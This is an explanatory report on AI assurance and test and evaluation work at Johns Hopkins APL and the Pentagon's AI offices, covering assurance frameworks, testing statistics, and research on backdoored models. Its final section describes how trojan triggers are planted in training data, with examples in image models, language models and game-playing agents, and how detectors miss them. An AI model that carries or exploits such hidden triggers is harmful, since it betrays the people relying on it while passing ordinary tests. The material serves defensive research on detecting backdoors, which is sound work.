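# AI assurance and military AI testing at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory

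## What APL means by AI assurance, and its role in the Pentagon's AI offices

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a nonprofit research center in Laurel, Maryland, and a division of Johns Hopkins University. It works mainly for the US military, and its other sponsors include NASA. It reported revenue of $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2020. The laboratory dates from the Second World War, when its staff developed the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. The laboratory's *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* (2020) counts the fuze as an early intelligent system because it sensed its surroundings and determined when to act.

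APL builds AI systems for its sponsors and helps them decide what evidence they need before relying on one. That evidence is meant to provide what people in the field call assurance, or grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk. Much of APL's defense work is not public, so outsiders know its assurance work mostly from planning documents, journal articles, slides, staff biographies and what its sponsors publish.

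APL is a university-affiliated research center, or UARC. The Pentagon can give UARCs work without a competition to keep access to skills it regards as essential. In return, UARCs accept limits, and APL describes them as free of conflicts of interest and of competition with commercial industry. Johns Hopkins APL's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) describes UARCs as trusted technical advisers and mentions strict conflict-of-interest restrictions, though APL's sponsors can include philanthropic organizations as well as government offices. These restrictions should let APL examine a contractor's system without having a rival product on the market, but APL can and does build its own prototypes.

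### Why a test score falls short

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions, measuring what it does, and judging the results against what its users need. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the US military divides this work into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check components, software and whole prototypes against technical specifications and the contract. In operational testing, representative service members use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible, to find out whether they can carry out the mission with it. For aircraft, the two phases traditionally do not overlap. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental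 testing.

Machine learning upsets this order because a model will sooner or later meet conditions absent from its training data, and its developers then have to retrain it. Earlier test results may no longer hold for the retrained version. The committee found no clear line between developmental and operational phases for AI, and an official from the Pentagon's operational test office told it that the office's established test designs were not sufficient. The committee agreed with the office that mission-critical and safety-critical systems need an operational test before every substantive update, although in future this might be a short test in a realistic simulation.

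If a detector finds 95 percent of the trucks in a set of aerial photographs, testers still do not know how well it works in snow or on trucks under netting, or what an analyst does when it misses one. Some early military testing had this limit. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video, produced tools that cut the time for evaluating a model from months to hours. According to the committee, the testing tools that industry had built through such projects checked the accuracy of models in isolation, focused heavily on computer vision, and did not yet fully cover complete systems.

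The committee turned to David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, for what the score does not cover. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. He adds that the people who work with the system must dependably use it correctly. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts.

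Under Tate's definition, assurance is relative to a particular use and to somebody with the power to approve it. A detector might be assured for sorting photographs that an analyst will check, but not for choosing targets. Testing a model alone cannot establish assurance, because Tate's condition about the users concerns training and procedures as much as software. Testing produces evidence, and somebody still has to argue from that evidence to the decision. The definition's weakness is that it does not specify how much is "enough", so an authority in a hurry could settle for very little.

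### APL's definition and its timetable

APL's own definition, published in its January 2020 roadmap, emphasizes the machine. APL defines an intelligent system as an agent that can perceive, decide, act within a framework of acceptable actions, and team with humans and other agents. The definition also requires trust, meaning that people have suitably calibrated confidence that the agent will perform as designed and ethically. Four long-range research goals, which APL calls "technology vectors", follow from this definition, and the fourth is safe and assured operation.

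The roadmap's definition of assured operation requires a system to be robust, resilient and reliable in "the full range of situations" it may meet when people use it as intended. The roadmap uses "robust" to mean able to withstand disturbances in real environments, and "resilient" to mean able to withstand deliberate attack. Robustness now commonly covers both, and resilience means recovery after performance has degraded. To show why attacks matter, APL reported that a small patch on a person had caused one of its computer vision systems to misclassify the person as a teddy bear.

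The reference to intended use narrows the task, but covering "the full range of situations" is still demanding. The same planners concede that no dataset, however large, can fully represent most real-world problems. If so, no test set can show by itself that a system meets the definition. The accompanying vision also calls for systems "guaranteed to pursue goals that remain aligned with human intent". APL offered no method for guaranteeing this, and it expected safe and assured operation to be as much an ongoing pursuit as an attainable goal.

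The timetable has three stages:

| Stage | Period from 2020 | Aim for safe and assured operation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Up to 3 years | Assured components and designs for single systems |
| Mid-term | 3 to 10 years | Assured groups of machines that withstand disturbance and attack |
| Long-term | 10 years and beyond | Alignment with human goals, sensitivity to risk, ethical reasoning |

The near-term work concerned a trade-off between modular designs, which are easier to assure and to connect to other systems, and designs that learn more of their behavior from data, which may perform better but be harder to assure. APL also wanted to narrow the gap between simulation and real-world tests. In the mid-term stage, which runs to about 2030, researchers are to characterize and set bounds on the unplanned behavior that several machines could produce when acting together. The long-term aim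 is a system that solves problems creatively and still produces outcomes consistent with what people intended. APL called this a grand challenge that would take decades.

The roadmap has no measurable thresholds for these stages, so it is hard to judge whether APL has kept to them. APL also put alignment in the most distant stage, but it became a daily engineering problem for companies building large language models well before ten years had passed.

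APL remarked that the academic field of AI safety had largely focused on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity as a whole. The laboratory wanted to engage with that field by bringing research closer to the practical difficulties of building systems for real use. Yet a few pages later, APL used the heading "AI Safety Research" for its own program on robustness, adversarial attack, bias and the risks of systems that keep learning in use. APL and the academic field therefore differed at least partly in vocabulary. APL began with systems its sponsors wanted to deploy soon, and treated alignment as a longer-term part of the same engineering problem.

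By then Johns Hopkins had set up an institute for this research. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a joint venture of APL and the university's Whiting School of Engineering, with $30 million from the university president's office. Its work covered the technology itself, the "ecosystem" of people and other machines around it, and policy and governance. In 2021 the institute was still in its formative stage, under one co-director from APL and one from the engineering school. It had given seed money to ten projects for 2020 to 2022, each with investigators from both APL and the university's schools, and it planned demonstrations involving autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care.

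The institute defines assurance more broadly than the roadmap does. LaPointe and colleagues include a system's effects on society, particularly on marginalized people, and they count public distrust as a possible failure because it could keep useful systems from reaching anyone. The university paid for this work itself, so the institute's projects are poor evidence of what the Pentagon asked APL to do.

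### Jane Pinelis and the case for several kinds of evidence

The best-documented link between APL and the Pentagon's AI offices is Jane Pinelis, a statistician. Edwards, in *Jane Pinelis Promoted to JAIC Chief of AI Assurance*, reports that she was APL's director of test and evaluation for algorithmic warfare, the formal label for Project Maven. According to her American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) biography, *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, she directed developmental testing of models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and language processing. Her team devised the metrics and recommended to Maven's leaders which models to field, and she oversaw tests of how people and models worked together.

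In January 2020 Pinelis became the first chief of test and evaluation at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office. She announced her departure in December 2021, and early in 2022 the JAIC brought her back part-time in a new post, chief of AI assurance. She divided her time between that post and a job as chief AI engineer at APL, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’*. At the JAIC she reported directly to the director, and her post covered both testing and "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its ethics policy on AI. A JAIC spokeswoman said combining the two would help put the ethical principles into practice through "a robust assurance process".

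Pinelis explained the change of title in a statement, saying that warfighters, acquisition officials and allies need different evidence to trust a system. Assurance could therefore draw on test metrics, formal mathematical reasoning and qualitative logical arguments, whereas a test chief would report the metrics.

She did not say what each audience needs, but it is easy to infer. A soldier wants to know how the system behaves in the field and what happens when it breaks down. The official has to enforce a contract. An ally may have no access to the test data and will want to know who checked the system. The National Academies committee came to a similar view about a year later, when it distinguished the confidence of testers, of users and of the policymakers who approve high-risk systems.

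The argument is sound within limits, but tailoring a case to each audience can become telling that audience whatever will persuade it. One safeguard would be to base every version on the same evidence, including evidence of failures, and to let someone outside the program see all of it.

By June 2022 Pinelis was chief of AI assurance at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC that year. She has since returned to APL full-time or nearly so, but accounts of her current job differ. An undated biography from CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists her as chief AI engineer of APL's Applied Information Sciences Branch, where she leads work on assurance products and testing standards for the Department of Defense. Her profile on The Org, a directory site, is headed "Chief Scientist, Special Operations", but its text still describes her as chief AI engineer.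 The CSIS biography is the better source, though it may be older.

### What APL supplied

For a time in 2022, Pinelis, the JAIC's head of AI assurance, and Chad Bieber, its director of AI assurance operations, both had jobs at APL. Bieber, a former Air Force pilot and, like Pinelis, a former test director of Project Maven, was a senior research engineer at the laboratory while he worked at the center, according to the biography in AIAA's *Chad Bieber*. The agenda for the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems under Operational Conditions* (2022), a workshop held that June, lists him under both organizations.

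*Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, a set of slides by Pinelis (2021), is the most specific public account of APL's technical work for the JAIC. The slides list APL, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the operational test office and others for research on sequential test design, in which testers use the results so far to choose the next test. They also list APL, the JAIC and several military laboratories as developers of a test harness, the software that feeds inputs to a model and scores its outputs. APL is the only organization listed for RAPT, a planning tool for tests of autonomous systems.

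On a separate slide, Pinelis listed frameworks, meaning guidance to help working testers draw up plans, and did not name APL. For assurance cases, the structured arguments that connect evidence to a claim about a system, she named a Pentagon center for test statistics, a British defense laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses. In October 2021, then, APL was named for methods and tools, while other bodies had the lead on guidance. A slide gives limited detail, though, and people on loan can shape guidance without their employer being named.

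Two years later APL did contribute to guidance for a different office, the Pentagon's developmental test office, on planning tests of AI-enabled systems. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wrote the guidance. Its slides on the work, *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), list APL among the academic partners who gave input, along with Virginia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech's research institute. Under the guidance, programs should bring in testers before the contract, make the delivery of test documents a contract requirement, and record for each model how evaluators will test it and what they find. It also refers programs to the CDAO's own test workshop and processes. The guidance does not identify which ideas came from APL.

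These documents show that APL supplied people, tools and advice. They do not give contract values, headcount or APL's share of joint work.

### Can one laboratory advise, build and test?

An adviser with a product to sell might steer the government towards it. APL's rules reduce this risk, because a nonprofit that doesn't compete with industry has much less reason to favour a particular product. The rules also make it easier for companies to show their designs to APL's engineers. Having builders do the testing is useful too, because people who have made such systems know where they tend to break.

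But on the page for its special operations work, APL offers its services both as a trusted technical adviser and as an end-to-end developer of proof-of-concept systems. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), APL promises solutions that are "quickly fielded and transitioned for development at scale". A ban on competing with industry doesn't stop a laboratory from judging a prototype its own staff designed. It also doesn't remove the ordinary pressure on anyone whose next contract depends on a satisfied sponsor.

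The roadmap contains a more technical version of the problem. APL's planners suggested that the datasets and simulations the laboratory had built over decades of testing could be crucial to developing new AI systems. That is a sensible use of expensive resources, but it would make them unreliable for testing, since a model trained in a simulator will tend to do well in that simulator regardless of how it performs elsewhere. The usual protection is to withhold some data from developers, as MITRE recommends for key data.

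In 2022 Pinelis oversaw testing for a Pentagon office that used APL's tools while she was also APL's chief AI engineer, which raises a possible conflict of interest. DefenseScoop reported the arrangement but mentioned no terms for handling decisions that affected the laboratory. The arrangement is not evidence that any test result was wrong. The government had few people who knew how to test AI, and borrowing them from outside was probably the quickest way to start the work. APL's access to senior officials has continued. In February 2026 Johns Hopkins APL announced that one of its researchers, Milan Nikolich, would chair the Pentagon's new Science, Technology and Innovation Board and that a colleague from the laboratory would be a member.

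On balance, the nonprofit rules are a good reason to prefer APL to a vendor as a judge of other companies' products, but a weak reason to accept its verdict on a system it helped build. The check on those systems has to come from someone else, mainly the Pentagon's independent operational testers.

### The offices after 2025

Both the CDAO and the operational test office have changed a good deal since APL's staff worked in the JAIC. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI, and the office's own announcement used much the same words (CDAO, 2025).

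A further overhaul grouped the CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit, the research agency DARPA and the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges and facilities. All four now report to the same under secretary, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The department's announcement, *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, also named Cameron Stanley the new head of the CDAO. "DoW" stands for Department of War, which the Defense Department has used as a second name since September 2025.

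Some analysts had warned that the move could sideline the CDAO or bury its AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) in May that the opposite was happening and that the office could move much more quickly. He may well be right about speed, but faster delivery does not show whether the office still asks for as much evidence before it delivers a system.

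The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook from the developmental test office, devotes a section to the CDAO's test strategy frameworks. Program managers can therefore follow those frameworks whatever happens to the CDAO.

Federal law gives the director of the Pentagon's operational test office a separate standing. Henninger described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, when she was the nominee for the post. The director reviews operational tests of major programs and gives independent assessments to the secretary of defense and Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive.

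The CDAO, the developmental test office and the center that runs the test ranges now all report to the official in charge of developing new technology. The operational test office remains outside that chain of command, but it now has far fewer people to review the repeated tests that retrained models need.

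## How test results become an assurance case

An assurance case supplies the argument that leads from test results to a decision to use a system. CDAO staff have written four test guides on gathering the evidence and a later framework, with an APL co-author, on making the argument.

### The four test guides

The guides cover AI models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. CDAO (2024) announced them in May 2024 as a first step towards more detailed guidebooks and codebooks. Programs do not have to follow them. CDAO's slides from that February, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), describe the intended readers as working testers with no expertise in AI. The office hoped to get those testers 80 to 90 percent of the way to a solution.

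Neither document credits APL with contributing to the guides. The slides name the developers of eleven testing tools, including IBM, MIT and Kitware, but APL is not among them.

Testers will obviously measure correctness, meaning how often a model gets the right answer. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing lists four more measures in its summary of the model guide: bias, explainability, robustness and resilience. Testers need these because a high correctness score can hide other weaknesses. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are trucks and 100 are motorcycles. It could have found 891 trucks and only 59 motorcycles, in which case the score of 95 percent would hide a bias that makes it miss about four in ten motorcycles. The score also wouldn't show how robust and resilient the detector is, or whether an analyst can tell why it marked a shadow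 as a truck (explainability).

The guide offers several ways to look for such faults. One is metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If they rotate an aerial photograph by 90 degrees, the detector should find the same vehicles. They can check this without knowing how many vehicles the photograph contains.

A model that passes its tests alone can still fail when engineers install it in a larger system. The systems integration guide therefore covers functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. CDAO advises engineers to test the AI component alone, then add it to the system in small steps and test after each one, because parts that work separately can interact in unplanned ways. Reliability normally means the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions.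 Machines often fail because they wear out. An AI component doesn't wear out, but its performance can drift as its inputs change, and even a dirty camera lens may degrade it.

Human-systems integration concerns how well people can use the system. CDAO groups thirteen concepts around the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. Seven concern whether users understand their surroundings and the system, three whether they decide to rely on it, and three whether they can direct it. Trust is well calibrated when people's reliance on the system matches its performance. CDAO advises testers to assess training on representative service members, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. It also says that no off-the-shelf measurements exist for explainability or emergent behavior.

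The operational guide covers any test under realistic mission conditions, including tests early in development. CDAO names five difficulties that AI makes worse: finding resources, generalizing from the test to the field, working out cause and effect, spotting new threats, and tracking drift. Few programs have the resources to test everything, so testers may have to prioritize edge cases and conditions that were rare in the training data.

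None of this establishes how much testing is enough, a question that CDAO's slides list among the lessons learned as one that AI makes harder. Under the guides, testers are to use integration results to create and maintain an assurance case, and programs are to submit their division of work between people and machine as part of it.

### The 2025 framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an assurance case and keep it valid. Of its seven authors, five work for the CDAO, Ariel Kapusta works for MITRE, and Shelby Holdren, listed last, is from APL. The paper doesn't list individual contributions. Many of its concepts, including the assurance plan, match an earlier MITRE process that Kapusta also worked on, described by Robbins, Eris and colleagues in *AI Assurance*. The newer paper adds Pentagon-specific steps such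 as approvals before fielding. This suggests that APL took part but that more of the ideas came from MITRE.

The paper begins by criticizing the separate reviews of performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, each with its own office, vocabulary and paperwork. A security team might check a robot for ordinary software flaws but never test its model with deceptive images. A safety board might then approve the robot's mechanical parts without knowing that such images could make it swerve. The robot would pass both reviews without anyone having examined this danger. Developers also have to repeat tests and rewrite reports for each office. Kapusta and colleagues want to combine all of this evidence in one argument.

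An assurance case supports a single top claim that, within its defined scope and for as long as it exists, the system will do what its users need without unacceptable risk. Some risk will remain, so the claim rules out only unacceptable risk. Harm includes injury, broken equipment, and damage to a mission or to society, so a detector that injures nobody but sends a patrol to the wrong valley has still caused harm. The system counts as "assured" only once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case.

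The process has three phases:

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for assurance | A need, a real or proposed system to meet it, and development records | System documents, assurance claims and a strategy for supporting them |
| Establish assurance | The system, its development records and the assurance plan | An assured system, an approved plan and assurance cases for the claims |
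| Maintain assurance | The fielded system and the plan's rules for looking after it | Continued assurance, or a return to an earlier phase |

To prepare, developers start an assurance plan and describe the mission, the system, its AI components, its expected use and its foreseeable misuse. They divide the top claim into sub-claims, decide what evidence each one needs, and set the rules reviewers will use to accept or reject the case. They also write the rules for monitoring and reassessment. Writing the acceptance rules before the test results arrive makes it harder to adjust the rules to fit the results, although the framework allows developers to revise the documents as they go.

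Establishing assurance is a loop. Developers plan an assessment, carry it out, analyze the results, fix what they can, and check that each fix worked. Assessments include audits, surveys, inspections and simulations as well as tests. Reviewers then examine the assurance case, and the loop continues until the stakeholders accept the top claim. The paper's process has no step for abandoning a system that keeps falling short.

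Once the system is in use, its operators monitor its performance and surroundings, collect complaints and suggestions, track versions, and handle incidents. Reassessment is due at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever somebody identifies a possible risk that the case did not cover. Retraining a model counts as a modification that must be managed under the plan.

### An illustration: finding vehicles from the air

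The paper has no worked example, so the one below is an illustration. Imagine a detector that marks vehicles in aerial images for an analyst to check. Its defined scope is daylight images of farmland in summer, from one type of camera. A team might split the top claim like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People use the detector only within its scope | Operating instructions, and an automatic check of each image's date, place and camera |
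| It misses fewer than 1 percent of vehicles | Trials on vehicles that the developers did not use in training |
| Analysts can cope with the false alarms | Counts of false marks on typical images |
| It holds up against attempts to fool it | Red-team tests with netting, decoys and painted patterns |
| Its marks reach the analyst correctly and in time | Integration tests on the real hardware |
| Analysts use its output sensibly | Trials with representative analysts at a realistic workload |
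| The team will notice if performance falls | Trials of the monitoring plan, including planted faults |

The sub-claims depend on one another. A detector that marked every square meter would miss nothing, so a low miss rate means little without the claim about false alarms. The team also has to argue that the seven sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim, because no test can show this.

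The claim about misses shows how much evidence one line of the table can require. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is exactly 1 percent, which is just too high. Its chance of finding any one vehicle is 0.99, and its chance of finding *n* vehicles in a row is 0.99 to the power *n*. Testers want a run so long that a detector this poor would rarely complete it by luck, say less than 5 percent of the time:

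0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

A detector that misses 1 percent of the time has a slightly better than 5 percent chance of completing 298 trials without a miss, so testers need at least 299. A worse detector is even less likely to complete them without a miss. If the detector being tested has no misses in 299 trials, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 percent. The 95 percent describes the procedure, which would pass a detector with a miss rate of 1 percent or more at most about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular detector has a miss rate below 1 percent.

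The test also often fails good detectors. One that misses only 0.5 percent of vehicles, half the limit, has about a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. Testers can allow for one miss if they plan 473 trials from the start. They can't extend a 299-trial run to 473 after seeing a miss, because a detector at the 1 percent limit would then get two chances and pass about 7.6 percent of the time. The framework has no rule against extending a run this way, which is a hazard because the process repeats until somebody accepts the result.

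The trials must also be independent. If the 299 vehicles came from ten photographs, and haze or a low sun affected every vehicle in a photograph alike, the testers might effectively have only ten trials. Ten trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 26 percent.

The test images must also be representative, which is in tension with the operational guide's advice on edge cases. Deliberately choosing difficult images is the best way to find faults, but the results do not show how often the detector fails in ordinary use. A team needs both representative and difficult images, and should keep the counts for each set separate.

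All 299 trials used summer images, so they don't measure how well the detector works in snow. Suppose it never misses a vehicle in summer images but misses one in ten against snow. If a fifth of the images show snow once winter comes, the overall miss rate is 2 percent, twice the limit, even though the detector missed nothing in testing. A new camera that changes the resolution or contrast can also raise the miss rate. The calculation from the trials is still correct, but only for images like those tested.

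The team can keep to the original scope and switch the detector off in winter, or it can run new trials. To claim 95 percent confidence separately for each of the four combinations of season and camera, it would need four clean runs, totaling 1,196 vehicles. If the developers retrain the model on snow, the team will have to repeat the summer trials too, with fresh test images. CDAO warns in its slides that teams will almost certainly get their first split between training and test data wrong, and advises them to save some data for later.

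Ordinary monitoring might not reveal the problem, because an analyst who checks only the detector's marks never sees the vehicles it missed. Somebody has to search a random sample of whole images by eye, or at least watch for changes in the inputs, to find out that a reassessment is due.

### What the framework leaves open

The 1 percent and 95 percent figures in this example are invented. Kapusta and colleagues set no levels of performance or risk, prescribe no particular methods for assessing risk or testing the system, and assign no roles. They left these open deliberately, because many safety and security standards already exist and developers can combine them more easily if the framework does not favor one. The framework also has to suit both traditional programs with fixed milestones and faster, more experimental ones. Their choice is reasonable, since an invoice-sorting tool and a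 targeting aid should not have to meet the same error rate.

Kapusta and colleagues expect programs to move faster mainly because requirements will be clear and consistent. If every program writes its own criteria, however, little beyond the document headings will be consistent, which fits badly with the expected gain in speed.

A bigger weakness is that the framework has system developers set the criteria stakeholders use to express their confidence. If a detector misses 4 percent of vehicles, its developers have a reason to propose a limit of 5 percent. Reviewers could object, but the framework leaves the choice of reviewers to the assurance plan and doesn't require any of them to be independent. It would help if the people who will rely on the system set the limits before the first test.

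Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's conclusion that practical use will need more detail on the steps and on how they fit existing policy. They list templates, guides, worked examples and a database of common hazards as future work.

### Arguing for the answer you want

Engineers in aviation and other industries have argued about assurance cases, often called "safety cases", since long before anyone applied them to machine learning. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a well-known criticism of them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't because of confirmation bias. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

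In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. It also found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby replied in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) by proposing to keep the assurance case but have its writers search for "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might be wrong, and address each one openly. For the vehicle detector, these might include snow, the ten photographs, and test images that had ended up in the training data.

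A list of defeaters answers much of Leveson's objection, provided that someone with nothing to gain from approval can add to it. Developers who believe in their detector will think of the defeaters they have already dealt with. The 2025 framework partly addresses this problem, because its assessments include a search for hazards and gaps as well as for support. But none of its steps calls for a record of defeaters, so a program could follow them all and still produce a one-sided case.

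### What has happened since

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that a program has tried the framework, the Pentagon has adopted it, or anyone has revised it. In May 2026 the web page for CDAO's *AI Assurance* initiative contained little beyond the words "Coming Soon", but a CDAO resource page still linked to the test guides in July.

Assurance cases remained part of the office's advice. Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, presented a toolkit that helps programs document an assurance case, along with a portal where they can share tools and evidence for others to reuse. He did not present either as an application of the framework (Johnson, 2025).

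The responsible AI office has had few people to promote any of this. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. That month, CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

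The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, but without monitoring, a team has little chance of noticing a change in operating conditions, such as the arrival of winter.

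The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes the timing harder. It calls for vendors' latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release and for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles in areas including testing and certification, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Under the framework, replacing a model would normally be a major change that calls for reassessment. Thirty days is probably enough to rerun a few hundred automated trials on stored images, but it leaves little time to find representative analysts, train them on the new version and watch them work with it.

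## Testing machine learning components

Rerunning a set of stored images shows whether a model still recognizes what it recognized before. It does not expose a fault that someone planted in the training data, and it reveals little about how the model performs in weather or with cameras that the images don't represent. A model that keeps learning after release can also lose an earlier ability between tests. APL researchers have worked on all of these problems, and an assurance case can use their results if it states narrowly what those results support.

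### Planting triggers in order to find them

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the training data. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some photographs of trucks and relabel them as cars. The model then learns to classify ordinary trucks correctly but to classify any truck with a yellow square as a car. Testing the model on normal photographs does not reveal the trojan, because they contain no yellow squares.

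Someone who buys a finished model may never see its training data and has to examine the model itself. To test a trojan detector, researchers need many models that they already know do or don't contain trojans. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, introduced free tools from APL that make such models in bulk. One module inserts triggers into images or text and records each example's true label, its training label and whether it has the trigger. A second module trains models on a chosen mix of clean and triggered examples. It then measures how often a model is right on clean examples overall, how often the trigger works, and how often the model is right on clean examples of the class under attack. A good trojan scores high on all three, because a model that also misclassified clean examples would soon arouse suspicion.

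The APL team tested the tools on handwritten digits, using triggers that made a model read a 4 as a 5. They varied the trigger's shape, position and rotation, the share of tampered data (from 5 to 50 percent) and one training setting. They trained 15 models for each of the 144 combinations, 2,160 in all. They then ran Neural Cleanse, an existing detector that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and checks whether one stands out. It flagged about 18 percent of the models in which the trojan had taken hold. The rate was about 20 percent when the trigger was always in the same place and about 14 percent when its position varied.

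All 2,160 models were trained on tampered data, so the experiment measured how often Neural Cleanse missed a trojan but not how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. If it flagged clean models at the same 18 percent rate as trojaned ones, its results would not help distinguish between them.

### What the IARPA program found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a much larger test under the same name, TrojAI, starting in 2020. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had never seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists twelve APL researchers among the evaluators, alongside staff of NIST, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering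 Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

The program's main score became the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger were arguably the most successful, and their best scores in five of the rounds were:

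| Round | Type of model | Models in the hidden test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence of how well detection works, because the hidden test set had only twelve models and their trojans used fixed phrases. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the tampered model exposed the trojan by completing the phrase as soon as it read "mercury". The Software Engineering Institute later took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tested them on models whose triggers worked less reliably. Such triggers are still useful to an attacker who can try them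 many times. The detectors' performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing.

Reese and colleagues therefore call large language models an unsolved security problem, despite the top score. They also conclude that a detector built for one type of model often fails on another, and that nobody can yet be certain they have removed a trojan.

APL is credited with building a dashboard that compared detectors on several measures and with showing a weakness in the program's original main score, cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. A detector that assigns a clean model a 0.999 probability of tampering incurs a penalty of 6.9, against 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, although both verdicts are equally wrong. One team limited its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and won the best cross-entropy of the round with an AUC of 0.958. Another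 submission had a worse cross-entropy but separated the clean and tampered models better, with an AUC of 0.992. Findings like this helped motivate the addition of AUC.

APL also studied the clean models that at least half of the teams wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of all clean models. APL compared the settings of these models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. The wrongly flagged models tended to have more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. The pattern did not hold in every round, and it doesn't prove that adversarial training caused the false flags. If the link is real, protecting a clean model against one kind of attack makes it more likely to fail the check for another.

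False alarms matter more in practice than they did in the program, where about half of the models had trojans. Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 models, 10 of which have trojans, and runs a detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. It will flag 9 models with trojans and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. Of the 892 models it passes, one has a trojan. A pass therefore cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900, which is useful evidence that the model is unlikely to contain the kinds of trojan tested. It can't show that the model has no hidden behavior, because an attacker could invent a trigger that no evaluator has tried.

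### Triggers in agents

Karra and colleagues also used the 2020 software to tamper with agents, which are models that choose a series of actions. They trained one to play a boxing video game and reversed its rewards whenever they applied a trigger, which shifted the numbers it received about the game by a fixed amount. Over 100 games of each kind, its average score was 52 with normal inputs and minus 63 with the trigger.

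That trigger requires an attacker to alter the signal between the game and the agent. Ashcraft and Karra later described a more realistic kind, which can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings, and the IARPA evaluators built an example. Their agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava squares. When it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it headed into the lava. In another simulation, other moving objects activated the trojan by following or flanking a small wheeled robot.

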